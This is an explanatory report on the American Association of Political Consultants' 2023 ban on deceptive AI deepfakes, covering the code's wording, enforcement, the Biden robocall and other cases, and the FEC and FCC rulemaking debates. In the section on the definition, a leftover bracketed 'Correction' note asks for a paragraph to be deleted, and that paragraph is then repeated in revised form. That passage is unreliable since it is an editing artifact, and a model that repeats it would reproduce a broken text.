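# The American Association of Political Consultants' 2023 condemnation of deceptive AI political ads

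## What did the AAPC declare in May 2023, and what does the wording cover?

On 3 May 2023 the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a US trade association for people who work on election campaigns, announced that its code of ethics forbids members from using deepfakes. A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, recording or video of a real person. By 2023 campaigns could make deepfakes quickly and cheaply with generative AI, software that produces new pictures, sound, video or text on request.

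Political consultants founded the AAPC in 1969. Its members make ads, run polls, raise money and advise candidates, and they work for both major parties. In its release, the AAPC (2023) reported more than 1,600 members and a board of 16 Republicans and 16 Democrats. The board approved the condemnation unanimously. Its even split matters because consultants from one party could hardly have written a rule about campaign tactics alone without seeming to aim it at the other.

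The board voted before the announcement, at the Pollie Awards & Conference, the association's annual meeting, which ran from 18 to 20 April in La Quinta, California, according to the AAPC's *2023 Pollie Awards & Conference*. On 25 April, President Joe Biden announced that he would run again, and the Republican National Committee (RNC) responded the same day with "Beat Biden", a thirty-second attack video. It was the first national campaign ad made entirely of AI-generated images, according to CFR's *Artificial Intelligence Enters the Political Arena* (CFR is the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank). The board's vote could not have been a response to the ad, although the AAPC published the policy eight days after the ad appeared. The published text names no ad. The release does not make clear whether the board settled the exact wording in April or only the principle, so someone may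 have finished the text with the RNC's video in mind.

Becki Donatelli, then the AAPC's president, said the board saw deepfakes as "a dramatically different and dangerous threat to democracy" and wanted members to understand that using them already broke the code. Larry Huynh, the vice president, spoke of voters who rely on straightforward political messages to make up their minds, and said he also wanted free speech, including satire and parody, to thrive in an advertising industry he put at $9 billion.

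Neither of them objected to AI itself. Three weeks later, Huynh, a partner at the Democratic digital firm Trilogy Interactive, spoke warmly of the technology in Roll Call's *AI could sway the 2024 elections, campaign pros say* (2023). His firm had used it, for fun, to make a video of a client as a superhero. With thousands of campaigns in 2024, he also expected some to ignore the AAPC's standard.

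### The code behind the statement

In the AAPC's *Policy Statement on Generative AI* (2023), the board took the position that the code already prohibits deepfakes, because it "currently clearly condemns false and misleading statements" and a deepfake is a deception at its core. The board added no new pledge to the code.

The association had used this method in the 1990s against "push polling", in which some campaigns phoned voters to persuade them while pretending to survey their opinions. The AAPC's ethics committee took up the practice in December 1995. The AAPC's *Statement on Push Polling* records that in May 1996, after 31 leading pollsters had written to condemn push polling, the board declared it a clear violation of the existing code. The method is attractive because every member must sign the code each year, so a board that only interprets the code can tell members they have already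 agreed to the rule.

An interpretation needs some support in the text, and the AAPC's *Professional Code of Ethics* is narrower than the board made out. None of its ten pledges contains a general condemnation of false statements. The fifth comes closest. In it, members promise to refrain from "false or misleading attacks" on an opponent or the opponent's family, and to do what they can to stop others from making them. In the sixth, they promise to document any criticism of an opponent accurately and fully, which is impossible with a fabricated recording. Both pledges concern only opponents, while the AAPC's definition of a deepfake also covers deception about parties, issues, and candidates whom nobody is attacking.

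A fake recording in which a popular governor endorses a consultant's client deceives voters about a candidate without attacking anyone. A synthetic clip of a well-known doctor praising a ballot measure also involves no opponent and no attack.

For cases like these the AAPC has to fall back on its more general pledges. Members promise in the first to avoid anything that "would corrupt or degrade the practice of political consulting", and in the tenth they commit themselves to free and fair elections. A consultant who passed a fake to a reporter would also break the seventh, on honesty with the news media. Under the ninth, members may not support a person or organisation that resorts to forbidden practices, so a consultant could be in breach by working for a client who makes deepfakes. (The other pledges deal with colleagues, client secrets, discriminatory appeals and the use of clients' money.)

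The first and tenth pledges are broad enough to cover the whole deepfake ban, but they could also cover nearly anything, and the board never specified which pledge it was relying on. This may matter little in practice, because the AAPC interprets its own code and is not a court. Still, a member who faced a complaint over a flattering deepfake would have a better argument than one who had used a deepfake to attack someone.

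### The definition, piece by piece

The AAPC defines a deepfake as "synthetic, computer-generated video, stills, or audio elements" that are "derived from a person's likeness, voice, or image". They must also be "so near realistic", and their maker must want voters to reach "deceptive conclusions alternative to reality" on the subject of a candidate, a party or an issue. The board said this definition held "at this point" and promised to keep watching the technology. It has not changed the wording on its website since.

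The definition's list of media omits text, so a false leaflet or invented interview written by a chatbot is not a deepfake under it. Misleading edits of genuine footage are also excluded because nothing in them is synthetic. Consultants seem to distinguish such edits from deepfakes too. Nicolas Magalhaes of the firm SBDigital remarked in Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the 'Deep-Not-So-Fake'* that people have long clipped and remixed politicians' words, but that the politicians at least spoke them. A tactic outside the definition can still be unacceptable to the AAPC. For example, a false leaflet about an opponent breaks the fifth pledge.

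The wording applies only to content derived from a real person's likeness, so it doesn't cover an invented riot or bombed city in which no actual person appears or speaks, even if the scene looks entirely real and misleads many people. It also doesn't cover one of the dangers that experts described.

[Correction: the paragraph just above ends in a broken source marker that I wrote by mistake. Delete that paragraph and this note; the section continues from here.]

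The likeness requirement excludes fabricated scenes in which no actual person appears or speaks, such as an invented riot or a bombed city, even though they can look entirely real and mislead many people. The Associated Press' *AI presents political peril for 2024 with threat to mislead voters* (2023) lists, among other dangers, a fake image of a local news report claiming that a candidate has dropped out. That image could be a deepfake if it included the candidate's face, but not if it showed only a headline.

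The AAPC's sentence combines realism with intent to deceive, though realistic content isn't necessarily meant to deceive. The sensible reading is that content must meet both conditions to be covered. Cartoons and crude fakes are not realistic enough. Huynh's superhero video used a real client's likeness, but it presumably was not intended to deceive.

The AAPC's wording refers to candidates, parties and issues, but not to the voting process. The Associated Press also mentions a robocall (an automated phone call) in which a candidate's cloned voice gives the wrong election date. The lie is about the date, but one can argue that the wording still covers the call because it also misleads voters about what the candidate said, and the AAPC would surely agree.

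The definition is harder to apply when a synthetic voice speaks a real quotation. Campaigns & Elections reported that the National Republican Senatorial Committee made a video in which an AI version of Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, speaks words he had given to a news outlet. He said those words, but not on that camera or in that tone. The definition does not settle whether this counts as a deceptive conclusion, because that depends on whether delivery is part of the reality.

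### Disclaimers, satire and uses outside advertising

The AAPC told members that a warning or disclaimer is "insufficient" to avoid the ban. The most common type of state deepfake law, by contrast, requires a disclaimer, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

The stricter line is justified because labels can be lost and only partly work when they stay on. CFR noted that in January 2023 a fake video of Biden announcing a military draft first carried a caption about AI but soon lost it as people shared the clip. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a video of a fictional local official admitting to a bribe. In their second experiment, 32 of 37 people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged him guilty because of it. Among those warned that this specific video was a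 deepfake, 16 of 34 did so, compared with 5 of 48 in a control group where background noise drowned out the confession. The warning removed about half the effect. The groups were small, and the researchers could not rule out that participants treated the video as part of a story about an invented man.

The ban also covers "non-advertising purposes in a political contest", so an AAPC member could not defend a deceptive video by saying that it was not an ad. The Washington Times (2023) reported that a source close to Ron DeSantis's rapid response team used that defence after the team shared a montage in June 2023 with apparently fake images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci.

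The wording is hardest to apply to satire. The AAPC distinguished parody from an intent to deceive, and said the audience for satire is "in on the joke". But viewers can also learn from a disclaimer that a video is fake. If a label worked perfectly, the video would deceive nobody and would hardly meet the definition.

The two clauses are consistent if a label counts as evidence of intent but does not settle it. They also reflect a real difference between jokes and attacks, since a joke fails when the audience does not recognize it as one, while the bribery experiments suggest that an attack can succeed even when it is clearly labeled.

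The AAPC's closing promise to stand by members' satire "when they use truthful and accurate images and quotes" is harder to defend, because satirists seldom use them. The Washington Times reported that Trump posted a spoof of DeSantis's campaign launch with Adolf Hitler and the devil among the speakers. Few viewers can have mistaken it for a real recording, so it is probably not a deepfake, but its quotes are plainly not accurate. A consultant who made it would probably not have broken the ban, but wouldn't have qualified for the promised support either. Read literally, the promise protects work that the ban never threatened, though the board may have meant only to give an example of safe satire.

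### Two videos under the definition

"Beat Biden" opens with Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris celebrating a victory in 2024. MediaPost's *RNC Uses 100% AI Dystopian Ad To Attack Biden* quotes the invented news reports that follow: China invades Taiwan, 500 banks close, migrants overwhelm the border, and officials shut San Francisco because of crime. Small text in the corner reads "Built entirely with AI imagery".

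The ad's images are synthetic, and those of Biden and Harris derive from real people. Their realism is uneven; Deseret News' *Republicans responded to Biden's announcement with an AI-generated ad* points to a campaign sign with the wrong logo. The condemnation most likely doesn't cover the ad, because the ad doesn't seem intended to deceive. No voter in April 2023 could conclude that Biden had already won the 2024 election, and the on-screen text includes the words "what if". The scenes more likely to mislead, such as the soldiers in San Francisco, contain no identifiable real person, so no part of the ad clearly combines deception with a real person's likeness. The ad's label does not exempt it. The AAPC did promise to apply a "broad standard", which leaves room for a stricter view.

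Suppose a consultant makes a lifelike video of an opposing candidate pocketing a bribe that was never offered, and labels it as AI-generated. The video is synthetic, realistic and false, it shows a real person, and its only purpose is to make voters think worse of the candidate. The label does not excuse it, and neither would a claim of satire, because the video contains no joke and its images are not truthful. It also directly breaks the fifth pledge, so the AAPC would not need to rely on its broader pledges.

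The answer would be less certain if a court had convicted the candidate of taking that bribe. The footage would still be invented, but voters would draw a true conclusion from it. The consultant could then argue that the video leads nobody to a conclusion "alternative to reality", and the AAPC would have to decide whether false footage of a real event is itself deceptive.

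## How can the AAPC enforce the ban, and has it punished anyone?

Borderline cases go to the Ethics Committee of the AAPC's board, which decides whether a member has broken the code. The AAPC lists reprimand, censure and the loss of awards or leadership posts as its typical penalties. It can also suspend or expel a member for serious or repeated violations. It cannot award damages to the victim of a fake, and it says the main purpose of discipline is educational.

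In its 2023 policy statement, the AAPC also made ads that contain deepfakes ineligible for its awards and encouraged media companies, advertising platforms and delivery systems to refuse to carry such ads.

Expulsion from the AAPC is a much lighter penalty than losing a medical or law licence, because political consultants can work on campaigns without a licence or AAPC membership. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) calls the policy a "voluntary professional standard, not a regulatory requirement". Expulsion mainly damages a consultant's reputation, and only to the extent that clients and colleagues hear about it.

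### How a complaint works

Anyone, including a voter, a rival campaign or the person whose face was faked, can file a complaint through a form on the AAPC's website. The complaint can rest on publicly available information, so a news report may be enough to start one.

A complainant has 180 days to file after they knew, or reasonably should have known, about the conduct. The published procedure sets no deadline for the committee's decision and has no faster track for the last weeks before an election. A complaint can therefore lead to a judgment on a consultant's conduct, but it is a poor way to get a deepfake off the air.

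Complainants must describe what happened and cite at least one of the code's ten pledges, and the committee rules only on the pledges they cite. Because the board didn't specify in 2023 which pledge deceptive AI ads violate, a complaint could fail by citing the wrong one. For example, a complaint about the popular governor's fake endorsement could fail if it cited only the fifth pledge, on false attacks, even though the policy statement clearly prohibits the ad. A careful complainant would also cite the broad first and tenth pledges.

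The committee then evaluates what it has received. It generally does not ask the complainant for more information, though it may contact the accused member, and the AAPC warns that it "is not an investigative body". This limit matters more for deepfakes than for most misconduct because someone can post a fake anonymously, and tracing it may take phone records or subpoenas that a trade association can't get. Outsiders also rarely have the emails that would prove an intent to deceive. The procedure suits cases where the maker is known and the deception is obvious.

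The code also applies only to active members, so it does not bind a freelancer who never joined or, it seems, a consultant whose membership has lapsed.

The AAPC will not answer questions about the committee's activities, and it publishes outcomes only when it chooses to. A limited search found no public report of a complaint, sanction or withdrawn award over AI content since May 2023. There may still have been some, because under these rules a private reprimand or a dismissed complaint would leave no public trace. But a secret penalty would not deter other members, and if the AAPC has punished anyone, it does not seem to have used the case to warn them.

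### The awards and the appeal to media

The award ban covers some people outside the Ethics Committee's authority, because non-members can enter the Pollie Awards. The AAPC's *Rules & Entry Fees* for the 2026 contest require all entrants to comply with the code. Television and direct mail pieces that criticise an opponent must also carry a citation that leads any interested person to proof of the claim, which would be hard to supply for an invented scene. But the rules do not repeat the 2023 bar on deepfakes, even though the contest gained a category for artificial intelligence that year.

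At least one judge of the 2026 Pollies reported seeing entries that the bar seems meant to exclude. The AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), an online survey of 213 US members from 7 to 15 March, quotes the anonymous judge describing submissions that used generative AI "to create falsified video content of opposing candidates". The judge was "deeply concerned about future misuse".

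This is one person's account, and it doesn't include whether the videos were parodies, won anything or were disqualified. Still, some entrants apparently thought such work was fit to show a panel of their peers, and paid a fee to enter it. The judges review entries without names, so a judge who noticed a violation would need the AAPC to identify the entrant.

The AAPC's appeal to media companies and platforms is only a request, and some of them could not fully comply even if they wanted to. US law forbids broadcast stations from censoring candidates' ads, so a station that objects to a deepfake in a candidate's ad generally has to run it anyway. Stations have more freedom to reject ads from outside groups.

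### The Biden robocall

A political consultant was responsible for the best-known deepfake of the 2024 elections. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of 23 January 2024, voters received calls in which a clone of Biden's voice told them not to vote. The calls also displayed a false caller ID, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2024), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone calls. More than 20,000 people received the calls, according to ABC 17 News' *Former consultant for Dean Phillips' campaign admits to role*, which also cited two technical analyses that traced the audio to software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs.

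The consultant was Steve Kramer, who had done work for Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman running against Biden for the Democratic nomination. Phillips had paid him over $250,000 around that time, but in an NBC News interview preserved by the AI Incident Database, Kramer said the idea was entirely his own and had nothing to do with Phillips. He boasted that $500 had bought him about $5 million in media attention and regulatory action. Ramer (2024) reported that $150 went to Paul Carpenter, a magician, for recording the message.

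Kramer said he had wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI, not to influence the primary. This would be a weak defence under the AAPC's definition, which requires an intent to deceive voters, because his plan relied on people believing that they were listening to Biden.

The AAPC responded on 27 February, a day after Ramer reported Kramer's explanation. The AAPC (2024) expressed condemnation "if these facts are verified" and described the robocall as "allegedly deceptive". It endorsed the FCC's ruling that month against AI-generated voices in robocalls and called on all consultants to follow its code. It did not name Kramer, referring only to "a political operative", and announced no ethics case.

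The statement also omits whether Kramer was a member, and no public evidence has turned up to settle it. The cautious wording would make sense if the AAPC expected to hear a complaint against him, because a board that had already declared him guilty would struggle to judge him fairly. It would make equal sense if he was not a member and the AAPC could only express disapproval.

If Kramer was a member, the case should have been easy. He had admitted his role, so the committee would not have needed to investigate who was behind the call. The fifth pledge is a poor fit because the call impersonated Biden without attacking him, but a complainant could have cited the tenth, on free and fair elections.

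The FCC proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer in May 2024 and adopted it on 26 September, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The fine was for violating the Truth in Caller ID Act, so its legal basis was the false caller ID, not the cloned voice. New Hampshire also brought 26 criminal charges against him, according to Georgetown University's Free Speech Project. Fortune (2024) reported that impersonating a candidate carries up to a year in jail there. Kramer denied suppressing turnout and pointed out that Biden had won easily as a write-in candidate. A jury acquitted him in June 2025.

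The League of Women Voters, a civic group, had also filed a civil suit in March 2024. Kramer called it meritless in CyberScoop's *Democratic operative behind Biden AI robocall says lawsuit won't 'get anywhere'* (2024).

The AAPC could still have disciplined him despite the acquittal. Its committee decides only whether a member broke the code and leaves questions of law to the courts. A professional code therefore has the advantage of covering conduct that is clearly unethical but can't be proved criminal, though it doesn't help against a consultant who never signed it.

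### The Trump–Fauci images

The first prominent test of the ban came on 5 June 2023, about a month after the AAPC's announcement, when DeSantis's rapid response account posted its montage of Trump and Fauci. Common Dreams reported that the news agency Agence France-Presse had found the pictures of Trump hugging and kissing Fauci were likely deepfakes. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the campaign to take the video down and to promise not to use deepfakes to trick voters.

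The images fit the AAPC's definition well because they concern a candidate and show two real people in an embrace that apparently never took place. A viewer would conclude that Trump and Fauci had embraced, although the campaign could have argued that the images only illustrated a fair point, since the post contrasted Trump's fame for firing people on television with his treatment of Fauci. The sixth pledge, on documenting criticism of an opponent accurately, also applies. If a member made the video, the committee should have found a violation.

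Common Dreams identifies no AAPC member among the people who made the images and reports no response from the association. Campaign employees may have made them without any consultant's help. In that case, a complainant could have used the ninth pledge, which covers whom members may support, against any members who worked for DeSantis. But a strict reading of that pledge would require consultants to leave a presidential campaign over one post by its staff, and it is hard to imagine a committee of consultants enforcing that. Anyone who saw the video on the day it appeared had until early December 2023 to complain.

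### The Schumer video

The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, posed a harder problem with its 2025 video of Schumer. The video used a real quotation from an interview with Punchbowl News and was labelled "AI GENERATED" in the bottom right corner, though such a label is no defence under the AAPC's policy.

Democratic consultants criticised the video at an industry conference in early 2026. Campaigns & Elections reported that Megan Sullivan of GtP Media thought the corner text was not enough. She suspected the makers would have dropped the idea if they had been required to label it properly. Reed Elman of HGCreative expected to see more synthetic voiceovers of real quotes. The article does not mention any response from the AAPC or whether the video's makers were members.

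The AAPC has since published the *Meaningful Disclosure Framework*, which is relevant to such videos but does not name this one. It sets out a test of up to three questions. Consultants first ask whether the content implies a factual claim, such as that someone said something. If it does, they ask whether they have independent evidence for the claim. If they have none, they ask whether the content itself is being used as the evidence. If it is, they must not distribute it, even with a label.

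The Schumer video implies that Schumer said certain words, and a published interview proves that he did. The test therefore ends at the second question, with advice to cite the source and, optionally, add a label. The Framework gives re-creating a public statement as an example of content that is acceptable on these terms.

That seems to clear the NRSC, but the Framework is not entirely consistent. One of its examples is an AI re-creation of a documented town hall meeting. Disclosure should be optional because the event is verified, yet the example calls for the label "Re-enactment" because viewers could mistake the footage for the original. Viewers could make the same mistake with the Schumer footage. The Framework also counts a change of tone as fabrication if it alters the meaning, so a version that showed him gloating over a remark he had made soberly might still fail. It also rejects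 generic labels such as "AI-generated content" as uninformative, so by its standards "Synthetic voice" would have been a better label than the one the NRSC used.

AAPC members are divided on the practice. In the March 2026 survey, 48% considered it ethical to generate realistic audio of a candidate reading a quote from a printed article if the ad disclosed this, and 40% considered it unethical. A year earlier, the figures were 42% and 46%. In 2026, 76% considered it unethical without disclosure. The question covered only audio and did not specify whether the candidate had consented, so the results probably understate objections to a video of an unwilling opponent. Even so, the Ethics Committee would be unlikely to punish anyone for the Schumer video, because members are divided and the Framework tends to support the NRSC's position.

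The NRSC has continued to use the method. In March 2026 it used an AI version of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, to recite his old social media posts, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*.

### What consultants and campaigns have done since

Consultants have adopted AI quickly but still worry about deepfakes. For the AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2025), two polling firms surveyed 200 current and lapsed members online between 22 April and 4 May 2025 and interviewed 15 current members in depth. In the survey, which had a margin of error of 6.8 points, 86% had used AI tools for work and 34% used them daily. Deepfakes that mislead voters were the most common concern about AI in campaigns, with 65% ranking them in their top three. In the 2026 survey, which had a margin of 6.7 points, daily use had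 risen to 57%, while the share worried about deepfakes was almost unchanged at 63%.

Most of this use falls outside the ban. Members valued AI mainly for drafting internal documents, summarising research and brainstorming, and only 16% in 2026 named creating videos, graphics or ad copy among its most valuable uses. Neither survey asked whether members had made a deepfake or whether the code had ever stopped them from making one. The surveys suggest limited faith in self-policing. In 2026, 67% wanted more government regulation of AI in campaigns, and a third thought industry organisations such as the AAPC should lead in setting standards.

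Counts of actual ads give a better idea of what campaigns do. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), published on 28 May, identified at least $19.7 million spent on ads made or enhanced with AI. By 4 September, the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) listed 164 such ads, with just under $80 million spent on them. Republican candidates and groups had sponsored 80% of the ads and the Democratic side 11%. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) counted more than 220 ads and $137 million by mid-October.

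The Wesleyan University researchers find the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own monitoring of television and digital advertising, and take the spending estimates from the tracking firm AdImpact. They acknowledge that they miss many ads. In September, 69% of the ads they found had no AI disclaimer, but the true share may well be higher because their method should make labelled ads easier to find than unlabelled ones.

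These totals include ads that would not violate the ban. Nearly half of the ads in the October count, roughly a hundred, showed AI versions of real politicians and so could meet the AAPC's likeness requirement. Some are clearly jokes, such as an ad from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, in which Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani sell a "political delusion pill".

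A more troubling ad, in Michigan, shows Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Viewers could believe he really reacted that way, which could badly damage him. In a Kentucky primary, an ad showed Representative Thomas Massie checking into a hotel and holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen, Axios reported. Its makers could say that they were mocking his politics. If someone filed a complaint against a member, the Ethics Committee would have to decide whether voters understood that the ad was a joke.

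The AAPC's charitable arm has helped collect material that could be used in a complaint. In July 2024 the AAPC Foundation launched the AI Political Archive with research centres at New York University and the University of North Carolina. Anyone could submit ads or posts from the 2024 elections that they knew or suspected involved generative AI. The researchers checked each item and tagged it by medium, level of campaign and type of disclosure. But the archive was built for research, and its published description mentions no role in enforcing the code.

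The foundation also commissioned a national survey of 1,568 likely voters, which Greenwood (2026) described in October in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*. Ninety-five percent found it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 93% still did when a notice disclosed the use of AI. Most voters therefore agree with the AAPC's refusal to accept disclaimers.

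Respondents are stricter than the AAPC about campaigns cloning their own candidate's voice. Eighty-four percent objected to an AI voice that sounds like the candidate, and 80% objected even with disclosure. The Framework allows a consenting candidate's cloned voice to read an approved radio script without a label.

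## Why did the AAPC oppose federal rules on AI in political ads?

Between October 2023 and the autumn of 2024, the AAPC opposed three attempts to write federal rules on AI in campaigns and endorsed one ruling on robocalls. Its main argument, made in two letters to the FCC, was that deception is wrong with or without AI, so a rule about AI would burden honest campaigns and miss many dishonest ones.

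### Does a fake of an opponent break federal law?

The first attempt at a federal rule involved the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. The FEC has six seats, and a rule needs four votes. The closest provision to a deepfake ban in that law is 52 U.S.C. 30124, on "fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority". It forbids federal candidates and their agents to pose as speaking, writing or acting "for or on behalf of" another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. It also forbids anyone to pose as acting for a candidate or party to raise money.

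In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, the FEC's Republican chairman gave an example from the 2000 elections. The campaign of Matta Tuchman, a Republican running for the House in California, sent a letter criticising the Democratic candidate under the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats. The real source appeared only in very small print on the back flap of the envelope. The FEC found reason to believe that this broke the law.

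Public Citizen (2023) argued that a candidate who posts a deepfake of an opponent speaks "for" that opponent, even if everyone can see who posted it, because viewers wrongly believe that the words are the opponent's own. Its example was a Candidate Jones who posts a fake video of Candidate Smith saying that the sun revolves around the earth. The Republican National Committee answered that the statute bans impersonating another campaign, not deception in general. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024), the committee's reading would let DeSantis's campaign lawfully share fake pictures of Trump hugging Fauci as long as it did not claim to act for Trump.

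The FEC's past decisions favour the Republican reading. Cooksey cited a 2014 case about a website that attacked a candidate named Aanestad, in which the FEC found no violation because the site never suggested that Aanestad was behind it. In 1993 the FEC had cleared a satirical mailer that attributed made-up statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the true sender. But neither case involved a lifelike recording. Someone who watches the Smith video can know who published it and still be wrong about who is talking, a distinction the FEC did not have to make in the older cases. Public Citizen's reading is arguable, though it requires a very broad interpretation of a provision about campaign authority.

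Even if the FEC had accepted that reading, the effect would have been modest. The first part of the statute applies only to candidates and their agents. Public Citizen conceded that a group campaigning independently of any candidate could therefore have made the same video.

### The petition and the AAPC's comment

Public Citizen first petitioned the FEC in May 2023, the month of the AAPC's announcement. In June the commissioners split 3–3 on whether to take the petition forward. The Republicans, led by Allen Dickerson, thought the FEC had no authority over deepfakes. Dara Lindenbaum, then the Democratic chair, was also "skeptical" but hoped public comments would help, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Seeks Comment on AI Petition After Earlier Deadlock* (2023). Public Citizen filed again on 13 July. On 10 August the FEC voted unanimously to take comments, and it received more than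 2,000 before deciding the matter.

Public Citizen's narrow petition asked the FEC to clarify that the statute covers candidates and agents who misrepresent others through "deliberately false" AI content, and it exempted clearly labeled content. The AAPC's own policy was stricter, since it made no exception for labeled content and also applied to members who work for outside groups. Public Citizen was in effect asking the FEC to read an existing rule as already covering deepfakes, as the AAPC's board had just done with its own code. However, a court can strike down a federal rule that goes beyond the statute, while the AAPC has final authority over its code.

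The AAPC filed its comment on 16 October 2023, the last day allowed. Four days later, it told members about the filing in an email, *New bills on AI for political ads, data privacy & more!* (2023), which also reminded them of their ethical commitment not to use deepfakes. The email does not give the comment's argument, and neither does *Advocacy News* (2024), in which the AAPC told members on 20 September 2024 that it had opposed the rulemaking.

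In a footnote, Cooksey quoted one line of the AAPC's comment, which said that AI content was still of a quality where "one can identify deception after careful examination". Public Citizen's petition made a similar concession, but the point is weak coming from the AAPC. Few voters examine a thirty-second ad carefully, and five months earlier the AAPC's board had condemned deepfakes as a danger to democracy. The line may have been a small part of a better argument.

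### The votes of September 2024

On 19 September 2024 the FEC voted 3–1, with two abstentions, against starting a rulemaking, according to the lawyers Torchinsky and Roberts, who described the meeting for the AAPC's website. It then voted 5–1 to issue a formal notice of the refusal and an "interpretive rule" explaining how it understands the existing law. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) reported that Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, cast the only vote against the interpretive rule.

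In its 2024 rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority*, the Federal Election Commission declared the statute "technology neutral". The statute applies to people who falsely claim to act for another candidate or party, whether they use AI, a forged signature or an altered document. The rule does not bind anyone, including the commission.

The FEC's guidance also leaves the main dispute open. It makes clear that using AI to forge a letter from an opponent's office is as illegal as forging one by hand, but not whether a campaign could post a fake video of the opponent confessing to a crime. The FEC said it would decide such matters case by case.

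Cooksey thought a fake of this sort was closer to defamation, which state courts handle. He added that the FEC had no technical expertise in AI and had not yet considered an enforcement case involving it, and that a ban on deceptive AI ads would probably fail the strict test that courts apply to limits on political speech. Weintraub accepted that the FEC's powers were limited. But The Regulatory Review reported that she thought the agency could at least have explained how it would recognise fraudulent misrepresentation and what difference a disclaimer would make. Her complaint is fair, because campaigns needed those answers before November and the commissioners had had the petition for over a year.

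Whatever the AAPC's reasons for opposing federal rules, the FEC's refusal to make them had support from both parties. Lindenbaum and her Democratic colleague Shana Broussard declined to support the petition and helped write the interpretive rule, as Common Dreams noted. The discussion at the meeting suggested that most commissioners believed they lacked the authority to make broader rules on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy (2023), two groups that work on election law and democratic institutions, had argued that the existing statute gave the FEC enough power.

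The AAPC described the outcome less carefully, telling members that the FEC had clarified that existing statutes already regulate "the fraudulent use of AI". This is true only of the narrow frauds in the statute. Torchinsky and Roberts used almost the same words, although their firm, Holtzman Vogel, had told the FEC in its own comment that the provision "is not a general false statements prohibition". A member who read only the newsletter could easily have concluded that federal law already banned deepfakes of opponents.

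### The robocall ruling

The AAPC did support the FCC's first step. On 8 February 2024, about two weeks after the Biden robocall, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. This 1991 law restricts calls that use artificial or prerecorded voices and generally requires the recipient's consent for such calls to mobile phones. In a statement five days later, the AAPC (2024) gave the ruling its "strong support". Huynh, by then the association's president, called it a victory for integrity.

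The AAPC had earlier asked the Supreme Court to overturn part of the same law. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), it challenged the ban on robocalls to mobile phones, which limited campaigns' use of such calls. Congress had made an exception in 2015 for calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the government. Six justices agreed that this unconstitutionally favored debt collectors' speech over political speech. But the Court struck down only the exception and left the ban in place, so the AAPC gained no new right to make robocalls.

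The AAPC's record makes more sense if its working principle was equal treatment for AI and older tools, rather than only opposition to deception. The ruling it endorsed in 2024 covers every AI voice, even when a candidate has agreed to the use of their voice and the message is true. But the ruling only placed AI voices under the restrictions that already applied to ordinary recordings. Campaigns could still run AI robocall programmes if they followed those rules, as the Elias Law Group, a firm that represents Democrats, pointed out. The rules the AAPC opposed would have put extra duties on AI alone.

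### Labels on television and radio

In July 2024 the FCC proposed requiring television and radio stations to announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated content, and to record the use of AI in their online political files. The proposal would not have banned any ads. The AAPC submitted its letter opposing the proposal on 19 September, the day of the FEC's votes, and made four objections.

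The AAPC first objected to the breadth of the rule. If two campaigns touched up their candidates' hair colour, one with an AI tool and the other by hand, only the first would need a label. An ad attacking that first candidate with misleading stock photographs and deceptive editing would need no label if it was made without AI. The AAPC added that the phrase "computational technology" in the FCC's definition could cover nearly everything made on a computer.

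A supporter of the rule could reply that the definition covers content "generated" by a machine, and that its leading examples are synthetic voices and actors. Retouched hair is a doubtful case that the FCC could have excluded in the final text, though the AAPC suggested no wording to do so. The AAPC's example of the dishonest ad is harder to address by redrafting, because viewers learn from an AI label how an ad was made but very little about whether it is honest.

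The second objection was that the rule left out digital platforms. The AAPC feared that people used to labels on television would assume that unlabelled ads on YouTube or TikTok were genuine. This could well happen, but the FCC does not regulate political ads on those platforms, so it could not have closed the gap by itself. Public Citizen had faced a similar difficulty with its FEC petition and answered that a limited rule would still be a very important first step.

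The AAPC complained that the AI announcement would use up airtime. It estimated that the announcement would last about four seconds, bringing disclaimers to nearly eight seconds of a typical thirty-second spot when combined with the existing statement in which candidates approve their ads. The proposed announcement alone would take up about 13% of the spot. The complaint is stronger for radio than for television, where a written label can stay on screen while the ad continues, as the one in "Beat Biden" did.

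The AAPC also worried that a label would make audiences distrust the whole ad, and a month later it cited New York University research suggesting this. Supporters of disclosure would say that voters are entitled to react as they like to the truth about an ad. That is a good argument for labeling a synthetic speech but a weaker one for labeling retouched hair, because voters would hear the same warning in both cases and could not tell which the ad contained.

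Finally, the AAPC argued that the FCC had no authority to make the rule. In its view, the Communications Act lets the FCC require public records, sponsor identification and equal access to airtime, but the FCC could not require AI labels by appealing generally to the "public interest". The FCC maintained that its rule would complement the FEC's work, and Weintraub praised its effort. The two agencies could therefore have worked side by side, but that doesn't mean Congress gave the FCC this power. It is unclear how a court would have ruled.

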